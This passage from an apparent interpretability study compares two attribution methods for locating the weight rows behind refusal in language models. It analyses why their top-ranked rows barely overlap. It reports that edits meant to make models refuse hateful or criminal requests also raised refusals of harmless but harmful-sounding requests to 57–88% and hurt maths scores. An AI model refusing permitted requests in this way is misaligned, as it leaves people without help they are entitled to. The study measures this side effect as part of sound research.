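Here the choice of rows clearly matters, unlike in the perplexity test. The first three categories are the best evidence. In the medical and legal categories, the random selection did not exclude rows needed for general ability, so removing 10% of the rows may have left the model unable to write a coherent refusal. A better control would use random rows that matter as little for ordinary text as the selected rows do.

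The edits were less precise than the results on matched requests suggest. On a benchmark of harmless requests that merely sound harmful, the attribution edits raised refusals from about 30% to between 57% and 88%. Models edited to refuse hateful or criminal requests also dropped 22 to 34 percentage points from a starting score of 51% on a school mathematics test. For each edit, the researchers tried 36 settings and reported the one with the most refusals that met their limits on side effects, so the refusal rates are probably somewhat too high.

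The two attribution methods produced these similar refusal rates from very different lists. In all four models and all five categories, the overlap between their top 1% of rows was 0.03 to 0.06. This is about 6 to 12 times the chance level, but each list still shared only 6% to 11% of its rows with the other.

Counting rows may understate the agreement. If one method selects a neuron's gate row and the other selects its input row, the overlap is zero, although removing either row silences the same neuron. The top 1% lists also differ from the sets that the researchers removed. For hateful requests, they removed 2% of rows when ranking by relevance propagation and 0.5% when ranking by integrated gradients, after applying the penalty for general ability. Still, accounting for these differences probably wouldn't turn an overlap of 0.05 into close agreement.

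### What redundancy implies

The study concludes that refusal lies in a "redundant subspace", where many different sets of rows can produce the same effect. Two good methods could then disagree. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 neurons contribute equally to a behaviour and that removing any 50 of them changes it. Two methods that each pick 50 of these neurons at random will share 2.5 on average, an overlap of about 0.03. Both lists are correct, since every neuron on them contributes and removing the neurons on either list changes the behaviour.

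By the same reasoning, an overlap of 0.05 between two lists that each contain 1% of the rows would be consistent with a pool of interchangeable rows making up about a tenth of the model. As with the redundant *an* neurons described earlier, this interchangeability wouldn't require a special backup mechanism, because thousands of small contributions could add up.

Another, less favourable explanation for low overlap is that only the few rows on both lists affect refusal. Removing each method's exclusive rows would help distinguish the two explanations. If the rows are interchangeable, these sets should still produce refusals. If only the shared rows matter, these sets should have little effect, and removing the shared rows alone should have almost the full effect.

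Low overlap therefore doesn't show that either method is wrong, but it does mean that neither list should be treated as *the* set of refusal neurons. The same edit can also have different side effects depending on which list is used. For criminal requests, the model edited with integrated gradients refused 8% of the matched harmless requests, compared with 0.8% for relevance propagation. Neither method was always better. Integrated gradients produced more refusals in nine of ten comparisons in the two smallest models, but each method produced more in five of ten comparisons in the two 8-billion-parameter models.

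Methods can also disagree because they measure different properties. For example, an apparent asymmetry between Chinese and English neurons disappeared under a different score. The two rankings may then both be correct, and their overlap shows how far the two properties coincide in the model.

High overlap is good evidence of reliability only if the methods tend to make different mistakes. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 neurons matter, and that each of two methods finds 80 of them but also wrongly selects 2% of the other 9,900. Each list contains 278 neurons, of which only 29% matter. If the methods' choices are independent, about 64 important neurons and 4 unimportant ones will be on both lists, so 94% of the shared neurons matter. If the methods make the same choices, all 278 neurons will be on both lists, and only 29% of them matter. The Jaccard overlap is 0.14 in the first case and 1 in the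 second, so in this example the shared neurons are more reliable when the methods agree less.

Relevance propagation and integrated gradients fall between these extremes. They treat nonlinearities differently, which should make some of their errors independent. But in the refusal experiment both used the same prompts and the same measure of refusal, based on the first word of the answer. Both could therefore mistakenly give a high score to a row that affects only how an answer begins.

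A neuron that ranks highly on both an attribution score and a selectivity score is a better candidate than one that ranks highly on two versions of the same score, because the two kinds of score have fewer weaknesses in common. Selectivity can pick out a neuron that doesn't affect the model's output, and activation times gradient can pick out an always-on neuron, but neither mistake makes the other more likely. Both kinds of score can still be wrong if the prompts are too narrow. For example, the attention dimension that ranked first for information gain and for ablation failed to detect network questions in new data.
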